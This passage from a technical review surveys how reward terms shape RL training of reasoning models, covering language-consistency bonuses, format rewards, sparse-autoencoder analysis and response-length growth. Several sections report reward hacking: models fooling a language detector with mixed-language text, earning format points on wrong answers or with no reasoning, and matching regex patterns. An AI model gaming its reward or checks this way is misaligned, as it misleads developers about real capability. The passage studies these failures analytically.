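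They trained on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the distilled model. The ablation crosses the language check with the alignment term. These are the averages over all ten test languages:

| Language check | Alignment term | Consistent | Correct | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 91.83% | 39.90% | 36.88% |
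| Yes | No | 95.80% | 35.78% | 34.43% |
| No | Yes | 17.80% | 50.52% | 9.33% |
| No | No | 15.48% | 50.04% | 8.08% |

The language check has by far the larger effect. It raises consistency by 74 points when the alignment term is present and by 80 when it is absent, and it lowers accuracy by 11 or 14 points. The model trained without the check still answered 78% of the Chinese questions in Chinese, but its consistency was zero for the other eight non-English languages. The paper therefore overstates slightly when it says that this model answers every question in English. The run without either term, which the paper describes as the worst, has the lowest consistency and combined score but the second-highest accuracy of the four.

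Accuracy fell much more than in DeepSeek's ablation, where the loss was slight. With the alignment term present, adding the language check lowered accuracy by 22 points on Korean questions, 16 on Thai, 15 on Japanese and 2 on English. On Chinese questions, accuracy was 2 points higher with the check. Keeping to one language seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the model is weak in that language. This may explain DeepSeek's smaller loss, since its models are strongest in English and Chinese.

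The two terms interact by 3.6 points on accuracy: the alignment term adds 4.1 points with the language check and 0.5 without it. A developer would therefore conclude that the alignment term helps if they removed it from the full reward, but that it is useless if they added it to a plain accuracy reward. The term probably adds little without the language check because the model already reasons in English on most questions, and so learns little from a comparison with its own English solution. The alignment term raised accuracy in all ten languages with the check, but in only six without it.

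The interaction on consistency is less convincing. The alignment term lowers consistency by 4.0 points with the check and raises it by 2.3 points without it. Almost all of the drop comes from Arabic, which fell from 74% to 33%, and almost all of the rise comes from Chinese, which went from 55% to 78%. Neither was a training language, and a repeat of the experiment might not reproduce either change.

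Each combination was trained only once. The researchers tested each run every five steps from step 320 to step 435 and kept the best checkpoint, which may have favoured some runs more than others. The bottom row's figures are also identical to those of a separate baseline trained on the accuracy reward alone, so the format check was probably missing as well. In that case, the top and bottom rows differ in three parts of the reward, and the estimate of the interaction between two of them is not quite clean.

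An ablation also tests only one implementation of a term. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek-V3 judge with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the combined score fell to 32.91%, below the 34.43% they got without the alignment term. The term's description had not changed, and it had helped when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

### The same bonus on different models

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning models from the French AI company Mistral, describes a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, 0.9 for a correct answer, and a bonus of 0.1 if a classifier finds that the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. In early experiments without any language constraint, the models had often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. With the new setup, they followed the user's language closely and maintained their reasoning performance, even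 in languages outside the training set.

The improvement can't be attributed to the bonus alone. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages at the same time, and it used the system prompt to instruct the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task. Separating the effects of these measures would take further runs.

Two other groups have tested a 0.1 language bonus more directly, comparing it with a run that had no language reward. Zhang and colleagues used both sizes of the distilled model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, used two newer Qwen3 base models after fine-tuning them on reasoning examples that included all five target languages. Both papers used the same five languages, and the table gives averages over them.

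| Starting model | Consistency: accuracy reward only | Consistency: with bonus | Accuracy: accuracy reward only | Accuracy: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 76.0% | 65.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0% | 93.3% | 32.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 7.3% | 98.2% | 40.0% | 31.8% |

The consistency figures for the distilled models count whole responses, while those for the Qwen3 models give the share of reasoning steps in the target language, so small differences between the two pairs mean little, but the difference between zero and 98% is large enough to be meaningful. In an add-one-in test, a language bonus would have had no effect on the smallest model and made the largest almost completely consistent.

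The size of the bonus explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues' version gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, so by the covariance rule English responses become more common whenever English raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points. M-Thinker's gate removes that trade-off, because a correct English answer to a French question scores −1 and a wrong French answer scores 0. The starting rate probably matters too. With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter model's language consistency reached 90% or more in four languages but stayed at zero in Korean. After its initial fine-tuning, that model had answered Korean questions in Korean less than 1% of the time, so the bonus rarely had anything to reinforce. But starting rates don't explain everything, because the smaller model began at about 50% in French and still ended at zero.

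These runs also make it more plausible that the language bonus in *Magistral* helped keep the model in the target language. In all four cases the training questions were in the target languages, but training with the accuracy reward alone still pushed the models out of those languages, so translated problems were not enough by themselves. Mistral, however, used different models and an explicit instruction.

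### What a language detector measures

Developers want reasoning that a speaker of the target language can read, but the reward is based on a program's output, which may not match how readable the reasoning is.

When Wang and colleagues reproduced M-Thinker on their own base models, they found responses that passed the language check while switching constantly between languages. In their example, the model reaches the correct final answer to a Thai question about odd numbers, but its response mixes Thai, English and Chinese, often within one line. The detector put the probability that this text was Thai above 0.999999.

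The plain bonus relied on the same kind of detector and worked largely as intended in the same experiments, so Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the combination with the alignment term. The alignment term rewards reproducing the steps of an English solution, which is easiest in English or Chinese, and a few scattered Thai words are enough to pass the detector. On the 4-billion-parameter model, M-Thinker wrote fewer of its steps in the target language than the run with the plain bonus (86% against 93%), but it was correct more often (35.2% against 26.8%) and also more accurate than the run trained on accuracy alone.

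This makes the four-way table harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured consistency with the same detection rule that they used in the reward, so their figure of 91.83% counts any text that fooled the detector as consistent. The 4.1 points of accuracy that the alignment term added may partly reflect better reasoning in Korean or Thai and partly reasoning that had slipped back into English, and only a separate measure of language could distinguish the two.

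Wang and colleagues provide such a measure. Their detector labels each line separately, and a response counts only if it is correct and a large enough share of its lines are in the target language.

| Share of lines required | M-Thinker | Plain bonus | Progressive code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38.2% | 31.6% | 37.9% |
| 95% | 22.9% | 27.2% | 34.3% |

M-Thinker ranks first under the loose requirement and last under the strict one. Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, progressive code-switching. They also capped responses at 4,096 tokens in training, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 16,384 in the first round. The Thai example is a single question. Still, the drop from 38.2% to 22.9% is hard to explain if the text was consistently in the target language.

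Their own method gives a bonus once the share of steps in the target language passes a threshold, which rises from 10% to 95% during training. When they replaced this with a bonus proportional to the share, consistency rose faster but accuracy was lower throughout. Both versions reward the same property, but the effect of removing the bonus would depend on which version was used.

DeepSeek's version, the proportion of words in the target language, has a different weakness. It could in principle reward padding, because extra words in that language raise the proportion even if the foreign words remain.

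### Does mixing languages harm the reasoning?

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a language consistency penalty. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They then compared the answer rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses with tokens from other languages generally scored lower.

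When DeepSeek suppressed language mixing, mathematics scores stayed level and coding scores fell slightly, whereas accuracy should have risen if mixing lowered it. This result is compatible with the correlation between mixing and lower accuracy in *Logic-RL*, because puzzle difficulty may confound that correlation. The puzzles involve three to seven characters, and harder ones tend to produce longer responses, which have more chances to include a stray Chinese word. Xie and colleagues did not train a model with a language term, so they did not test the effect of mixing itself.

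Xie and colleagues' training curves are also evidence against harm. Chinese words became more common in the responses as training went on. By the covariance rule, a habit that lowered the reward among responses to the same puzzle should have become rarer. The rise could be a side effect of updates that favoured something else, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong penalty on mixed responses. Xie and colleagues suggest that certain Chinese tokens might lead to internal states that help under their reward, which would be the opposite of their main finding.

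Experiments on language choice gave results consistent with DeepSeek's. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* tested a Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems, with and without instructions to use a particular language. The model often did better when it was free to choose the language than when it had to answer in English. In a further experiment, a model trained on rollouts in several languages averaged 70.6% on four English-language benchmarks, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on English rollouts. These experiments mostly concern which language the model uses for a whole response, so they are only indirect evidence about mixing languages within one, but they suggest that a strict language reward can stop a model from using other languages when they would help.

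### Where the mixing starts

There is less evidence on origins, and it concerns two behaviours that a consistency score does not distinguish. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, whereas the models Zhang and colleagues trained without a language check mostly switched to English for the whole response.

Language mixing and language drift can both develop without being rewarded. Xie and colleagues trained only on English data with no language term, but Chinese words still appeared in the reasoning. After initial fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' small model used language consistently on 24% of questions in the five training languages, and RL on the accuracy reward reduced that to zero. They also cite *Cross-lingual Collapse* (Park et al., 2025), which found that GRPO amplifies the language imbalances of pretraining within a few hundred updates, and that a language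 reward slows this drift but greatly reduces accuracy.

One explanation consistent with the evidence is that pretraining makes a model stronger in some languages than others, and the accuracy reward then favours whichever language leads to more correct answers. This would explain the switch to English. It explains less well why isolated Chinese words appear in English reasoning, since no one has shown that they give an advantage. A direct test would apply the same RL recipe to base models that differ only in the languages of their pretraining text. The experiments described here change the reward or the fine-tuning examples, but not the pretraining.

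### A search agent with five terms

Interactions between reward terms become harder to track as more terms are added. Verma reports the effects of dropping some of the five terms in his search agent's reward. An agent trained only on F1, which scores the overlap between its answer and the reference answer, collapsed, while the agent trained on the multi-part reward did not. Without the behavioural rewards, the agent made excessive tool calls.

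Both comparisons remove several components at once. They suggest that something in the removed group mattered, but they can't show which component it was or whether two of them had the same effect. How Verma combined the components also mattered. After training exploited the multi-objective reward, he made it conditional on a correct answer.

He ran his experiments on one or a few GPUs, and his book discusses the resulting limits unusually openly. In one evaluation, the ranking of his models changed when he increased the number of test questions from 36 to 500. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500, so the smaller test could not have separated models of similar quality. More test questions do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from relying on a single training run.

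The tool-call finding is easier to believe, because a sudden large increase in calls is easy to spot in a few dozen responses, and an F1 score doesn't penalize unnecessary searches. The collapse is harder to attribute to the missing terms, because small RL runs also collapse for other reasons. In one of Verma's runs, the variety of the search agent's outputs collapsed at step 30, and the fix he settled on for that kind of failure changes the training algorithm, not the reward.

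## Does the format reward improve reasoning or only presentation?

In an ablation, accuracy is measured by a program that can only grade answers it can find. If measured accuracy falls when a developer removes the format reward, the model may be reasoning less well, or it may be solving just as many problems but writing the answers in a form the program cannot read.

### How a wrapper raises the score

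A mathematics grader usually searches the response for a wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags or a box, and extracts the text inside. It then converts that text and the reference answer to a standard mathematical form and compares them. If it finds no wrapper, the response scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before RL, their model worked out the correct answer to a question about DVDs but left out the answer tags and got no credit. After RL, it wrote essentially the same arithmetic, added the tags and scored 1.

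They use three measures to tell such cases apart. Strict accuracy is the share of responses that give the correct answer in the required wrapper. Lenient accuracy is the share that give the correct answer in any format. The tag rate is the share that contain a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is correct. If correct answers are no more or less likely to have a wrapper than wrong ones, strict accuracy equals lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

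| Model | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| After learning only the wrapper | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| After also learning to solve ten more problems | 70% | 90% | 63% |

Strict accuracy triples in the second row although the model solves no more problems. In the third row, the ten extra problems add 9 points. If the model had learned to solve them before it learned the wrapper, they would have added only 3, because it would have wrapped only 30% of its answers. The share of the gain credited to reasoning therefore depends on which change we count first. Similarly, there is no single correct way to divide credit between two interacting reward terms.

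Lenient accuracy also depends partly on presentation. Du and colleagues' lenient grader looks for a box, then for answer tags, and otherwise takes the last number in the response. A model that gives the right answer without a box or tags and then mentions another number gets no credit. If training teaches it to stop after the answer, its lenient accuracy rises even if its mathematics doesn't improve.

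### Learning the format from the accuracy reward

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters without a format reward. A response scored 1 if the text between its answer tags matched the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The models still learned the format early in training.

Two things encouraged the models to use the format without a separate format reward. An answer without the tags couldn't be graded, so the accuracy reward also reinforced the format. The prompt template also included two instructions to use answer tags and supplied the opening "think" tag. Hu, Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that, with this template, the base model often produced well-formatted responses even before reinforcement training. The experiment shows that a separate format reward is unnecessary under these conditions,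 but it doesn't show that the format would appear without any reward for it.

The covariance rule can be used to predict how such a reward divides its effect between the wrapper and the reasoning. For one question, let S be strict accuracy, L lenient accuracy and T the tag rate. Only responses that are both correct and wrapped earn the reward, so for a small step

change in T ∝ S(1 − T), and change in L ∝ S(1 − L).

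The less common of the two, wrapped responses or correct ones, increases faster. If we treat the rates in the invented example as those for a single question, the values before training are 0.126 for the wrapper and 0.072 for correctness. Once 90% of responses have the wrapper, the values are 0.054 and 0.216. The reward first acts mainly on presentation, and its effect on correctness then triples because most correct answers now earn it. Learning the format can therefore help a model learn to reason, even if the format contributes nothing to the reasoning.

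The same formula suggests that a strict wrapper does harm when the base model almost never uses it, because S is then close to zero and the model learns slowly even on problems it often solves. *SimpleRL-Zoo* similarly reports that requiring answers in a box discouraged exploration, especially in base models that were poor at following instructions, and lowered the performance they eventually reached. Hu, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because their base models already used the tags often.

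Some systems cannot run without the right format. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model reasons in rounds, and a parser extracts a summary from each round to build the next prompt. A malformed response ends the attempt, so it almost always earns a low task reward. The paper therefore leaves out a separate format reward, arguing from the system's design that such a reward would be largely redundant and might encourage the model to match a template at the expense of reasoning.

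### Earning format reward without solving the problem

A separate format reward can also give points to wrong answers. Verma's book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a model that collected the format points while failing the problems. Under GRPO, even a format reward with a small weight can produce full-sized updates on questions that the model cannot solve. Suppose that none of the 16 rollouts for a hard question is correct and eight of them use the tags. Only the format reward then varies between rollouts. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 for the rollouts with tags and −1 for the others, whether the term has a weight of 1 or 0.1.

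Verma's remedy is to multiply the format score by the correctness score, so format counts only when the answer is right. But the model then learns nothing about format from a question that no rollout solves.

*FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to inspect. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to stop inspecting frames. A bare guess reliably earned the format reward, whereas inspecting a frame risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. The researchers dropped the format reward. Their system already ended any attempt that contained an invalid action, so the accuracy reward still discouraged formatting errors.

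*MEM1* (2025), which trains agents to answer several questions over many turns, reports a similar trade-off. An agent trained with a format penalty learned faster but ended with an exact-match score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 for an agent trained only on outcomes. Its peak token use was also lower, averaging 515 against 640. The researchers suggest that the penalty taught the structure quickly but restricted the search for good reasoning strategies. However, a formatting error also ended the turn, so the lower score could come from interrupted attempts as well as from the penalty.

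A model can keep earning format reward after it stops writing out any reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The format reward added half a point each for the "think" tags and an answer line, and subtracted half a point for each one that was missing. Partway through training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward.

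Its predictions were about as accurate as those of a model that still reasoned coherently. It was correct on 72.7% of the 869 test pairs and the other model on 71.4%, a difference well within sampling error. A model that Mule and colleagues had fine-tuned to give only the answer reached 77.1%. Neither reward, therefore, did much to encourage continued reasoning on this task. The format reward probably did not cause the loss of reasoning once every rollout was earning it. It may have contributed earlier, since a shorter response has fewer chances to break the format, but we cannot tell without a run that omits this reward.

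Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The model began repeating three or four sentences before its answer. Fine-tuning the model on reasoning examples before RL worked better. When the RL algorithm was DAPO, the fine-tuned model continued to reason coherently. With Dr. GRPO, its reasoning shrank to superficial justifications, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description included a date. So the same correctness and format rewards led to quite different reasoning depending on the starting model and the algorithm.

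### Rewarding a pattern in the reasoning

A reward that checks the text between the tags might be better. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CLARITY* with multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. In a pilot study, ordinary RL raised final-answer accuracy, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. They added a consistency reward, which uses a small language model to identify the options that the reasoning supports and compare them with the final answer.

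When regular expressions, which search for fixed patterns of text, replaced this reader, answer accuracy on the validation questions fell by 11.4%. The model wrote shorter responses tailored to the patterns and barely improved on tasks outside the training domain. The regular expressions were meant to measure whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, but they rewarded particular phrases, much as a format reward does.

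Patterns were still useful as a temporary measure. In a short first stage, Lin and colleagues used regular expressions to reward responses that analysed one option at a time, whether or not the answers were correct. They dropped this reward in the second stage, when the language model began checking consistency. When they skipped the first stage, responses became much shorter and worse, because superficial reasoning is easier for a small model to check.

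Their main results also show that a model's reasoning can become more consistent with its answers without the answers becoming more accurate. Averaged over law and medicine, two-stage training raised consistency from 75.3% to 91.6%, while final-answer accuracy fell from 61.1% to 59.3%. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 51.4% to 56.0%. Readers who want trustworthy explanations would consider this an improvement, even though a leaderboard that counts final answers would show a slight loss.

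### When a format rule helps

Format rewards sometimes improve performance. *SSRL* (2025) trains a model to search its own knowledge like a search engine, using set tags for thinking, searching and recording information. Adding the format reward improved results on every benchmark, for both base and instruction-tuned models. Without it, responses grew much longer. The researchers conclude that the structure keeps the reasoning organised, but some of the gain could come from answers being easier to extract.

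A format rule can teach a model to stop after it has answered. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies zero-RL to a model with a trillion parameters, compared two rules. Under the looser rule, which required only a pair of "think" tags, the model added endless garbled text after its answer, and its reward stagnated. The stricter rule also required answer tags and gave no credit unless the response ended properly after the final tag. This prevented the runaway text.

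*PrAg-PO* (2026) tried to solve the same problem by allowing fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer. That rule caused training to collapse early and substantially reduced performance. The paper recommends adding simple format rewards to the accuracy reward and warns against complicated conditions. The outcomes may differ because of the models or other settings, or because a 70-character limit penalises an ordinary closing sentence, while *Ring-Zero*'s rule gives the model an unambiguous place to end.

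*PrAg-PO* favours adding the format reward, whereas Verma advises multiplying it. Each could be right for a different kind of model. A model that rarely solves a problem needs some other source of reward to learn the layout, but one that already knows the layout gains little from being rewarded for it on wrong answers.

### Looking for the change inside the model

Du and colleagues examined what RL had changed inside a model as well as in its output. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they call the base model, though "starting model" is more accurate because it had already been instruction-tuned. The reward was a single check, passed only if the answer was correct and appeared in answer tags or a box.

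As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In this model the list has 1,536 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses combinations of entries to represent things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to break these lists down into more interpretable parts. It approximates a list of activations x as

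x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. It is sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero. Du and colleagues' SAE has a dictionary of 12,288 features and uses only the 32 strongest for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by examining the tokens on which it is most active.

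Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in the next, which makes the checkpoints difficult to compare. Du and colleagues' method, Fixed-SAE Track, pools the activations from all the checkpoints, trains one SAE on them and freezes it. That SAE then encodes every checkpoint's activations, so each feature number always refers to the same direction. A feature's drift is its average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start.

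They followed 13 checkpoints from step 0 to step 600 of a GRPO run. Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were concentrated near the output. In separate SAEs for five of the model's 28 layers, the largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem and for connecting text were among those that weakened.

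Du and colleagues describe the growing features as formatting scaffolds. That description fits paragraph breaks well but arithmetic operators less well, since a model that writes more plus signs may be doing more of its calculation in the text.

A second analysis selected features whose average strength followed the training reward across checkpoints. A feature active on paragraph breaks had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the reward, and two features for steps had correlations of 0.92 and 0.84. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with a reward that also rises, and the researchers could choose from thousands of features. The correlation is also with the total reward, so it cannot separate the effect of correctness from that of the wrapper.

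A higher reward does not always mean higher accuracy. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on GSM8K, with two seeds for each setting. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model earned the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model was the most accurate.

### Steering the starting model

Steering tests more directly what a feature does. Researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text and observe how the output changes. Du and colleagues added the directions of the growing features to layer 27 of the starting model, at several strengths and without further training.

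| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At strength 10, the steered model did about as well as the trained model on all three measures. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The published confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so strict accuracy rose from 6 correct answers to 23 with steering and 21 with RL. Under lenient scoring, the count rose from 33 to 40 with steering and 37 with RL, but the intervals overlap so much that reasoning may not have improved. Most of the gain from this short training run was in presentation.

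The choice of grader nearly hid this result. An earlier version of the analysis, which measured only lenient accuracy and used much stronger steering, led to the conclusion that steering was useless or harmful.

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but the table does not support that figure. Strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and 0.125 with RL, a recovery of 114%. With so few problems, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues also report the best of four steering strengths, which tends to inflate the steered model's score.

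### Signs of better reasoning

The short run had stopped improving because its learning rate had decayed towards zero. Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Compared with the starting model, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408 and the tag rate from 0.108 to 0.983. Nearly every answer now had a wrapper, so the strict and lenient scores were the same.

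They interpret the rise in lenient accuracy as a modest improvement in reasoning. The rise fits the prediction that a combined reward acts more strongly on correctness once the wrapper is common. If the test again had 120 problems, which fits the reported rates, the model solved 13 more than before. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −1 to 23 percentage points. The result also comes from one training run, and some of the gain could come from the lenient grader finding wrapped answers more reliably than unwrapped ones.

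A comparison with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, suggests that the answer depends on problem difficulty. Under a different evaluation procedure, few-shot prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL-trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Showing the model how to answer therefore improved accuracy almost as much as RL did on GSM8K, but only about a third as much on MATH-500.

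Du and colleagues next asked whether the model could already have solved the newly solved problems before training. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards when it always chose the most probable next token. They then sampled the pre-RL model 64 times on each problem.

| Samples allowed (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
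|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k before RL | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems at least once and succeeded on almost a quarter of single attempts. RL had therefore raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. With a sample of only 29, the untrained model might still have been unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems, and GSM8K is too easy to settle whether RL adds new ability on harder tasks.

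The study also identified a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. When Du and colleagues removed these features from the trained model's activations, lenient accuracy fell from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. The model still wrote solutions that appeared structured, but the intermediate steps contained wrong numbers. Removing a comparable set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008. Removing the arithmetic features had little or no effect on tests of logic and general knowledge.

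Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model raised accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. During generation, these features stayed active in the trained model but faded in the starting model, so Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on a process that the model has to sustain and that a constant intervention cannot replace. They chose these features partly because RL had amplified them, so training strengthened more than formatting. The size of the effect of removing the features is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives losses on GSM8K of both 0.30 and 0.34 to 0.37.

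### From a feature to a reward term

None of these tests attributes a feature to a reward term. Steering shows that strengthening certain features is sufficient to produce the wrapper more often, but another cause could strengthen the same features. Few-shot prompting, which involves no reward, seems to do so in part. The changes it produced in the starting model's features correlated at 0.46 with those from RL.

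The evidence also comes mostly from a very small model. Similar formatting features grew in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but removing features from those models gave inconclusive results. Even in the small model, the SAE left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed a large change. The features that weakened were more consistent across training algorithms than those that grew. The overlap between GRPO and REINFORCE was 0.61 for the most weakened features and 0.28 for the most strengthened, where 1 means identical sets. The paper also announces a synthetic benchmark to test whether RL can create new features, but reports no results from it.

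Other researchers have compared models before, during and after training. Du and colleagues mention SAE Track (Xu et al., 2025), which fine-tunes the SAE from one checkpoint to fit the next, and crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for different models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), includes further examples. Park et al. (2025) found that SFT produced many new attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that supported reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. Cai et al. (2025) traced almost all of the gain in reasoning to a single dominant direction in the parameter changes. These comparisons help to distinguish RL from SFT, but they do not separate the effects of individual reward terms.

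Fixed-SAE Track could test the effect of a reward term if researchers varied the reward. They could train the same starting model with two versions of the accuracy reward, one that requires the wrapper and one that accepts a correct answer in any format, with several seeds for each, then encode all the checkpoints with one dictionary. If the paragraph and delimiter features grew only in the runs that required the wrapper, the requirement would be a likely cause. If they grew equally in both, their growth would have to come from the reward for correct answers, the algorithm or the starting model's existing tendencies.

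## Why do answers grow longer during training?

R1-Zero's average response grew steadily during training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither of its reward terms measured length. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation and treats it as a sign that the model was learning to spend more time on reasoning.

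Several other causes are possible. If longer reasoning reached the correct answer more often, the accuracy reward would have favoured it. The loss formula, which combines the advantages of all the tokens into the quantity that training minimises, could have penalised long wrong answers too lightly. Any reward term for length also matters, and so does the cap on response length, because a response that hits the cap before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward.

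To tell these causes apart, researchers can change only the loss formula, only the reward's length term, or only the training questions. Changing the questions alters how often long reasoning helps.

### When correct answers are longer

The covariance rule works for length as well as for habits. If the loss does not divide by length, one small step changes the average length in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (mean length of correct rollouts − mean length of wrong rollouts),

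where p is the share of rollouts that are correct. Responses to a question therefore lengthen only if the correct ones are already longer. *Cliff* (2026) derives the same condition for GRPO and concludes that a model cannot exploit the reward by padding its answers, since length brings no gain unless longer responses are more often correct.

Whether answers grow longer depends on the training questions. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model that takes both images and text. Its responses became much shorter when they used only a dataset of mixed visual and scientific questions, but grew longer when they added a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They used the same algorithm both times and attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics requires.

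Longer responses to easy questions are harder to explain. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that RL lengthened responses even to questions that the model always answered correctly. The accuracy reward has no direct effect on such questions, so the growth must have carried over from others. The paper suggests that training on hard questions makes the model more likely to write words that start a new stretch of reasoning, whatever it is asked. SFT on the same base model also lengthened these responses, so the growth does not require a reward.

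### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout and then over the rollouts, so each token's weight in the update is the rollout's advantage divided by the number of tokens in the rollout. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, every token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this smaller penalty per token teaches the model to prefer long responses among its wrong ones. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens receives more credit.

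An invented group of four rollouts shows how the two effects combine. Two are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

| Rollout | Weight without the division | Weight with the division |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0010 |
| Group average | 0 | −0.0015 |

Under the covariance rule, a response becomes more probable if its weight is above the group average. Without the division, both wrong answers become less probable. They average 550 tokens and the correct ones average 400, so the average length falls. With the division, the 1,000-token wrong answer is slightly above the group average and becomes a little more probable, while the 100-token one loses the most probability. The average length therefore rises, even though the rollouts and the reward are the same.

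If every correct answer had a wrong counterpart of equal length, wrong answers would still get longer and correct ones shorter, but the average length would stay the same. Liu, Yin and colleagues similarly argue that the bias has a "not very significant" effect on training because correct and wrong rollouts contribute about equally to a GRPO update.

### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their explanation on a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on MATH questions with only an accuracy reward, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by length. In both runs, responses lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter and maintained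 accuracy. The reported reduction in length is mainly in wrong answers, as the theory predicts, because GRPO's division by length already favoured brevity in correct ones.

*R²PO* (2026) measured answer lengths on 100 GSM8K problems before training and after 100 steps of a small GRPO run. Correct answers averaged 211.6 tokens before and 212.0 after, while wrong answers grew 5%, from 281.2 to 295.3. This fits the bias, but wrong answers may instead have grown because the trained model was failing on harder problems, and the comparison does not include a run without the division.

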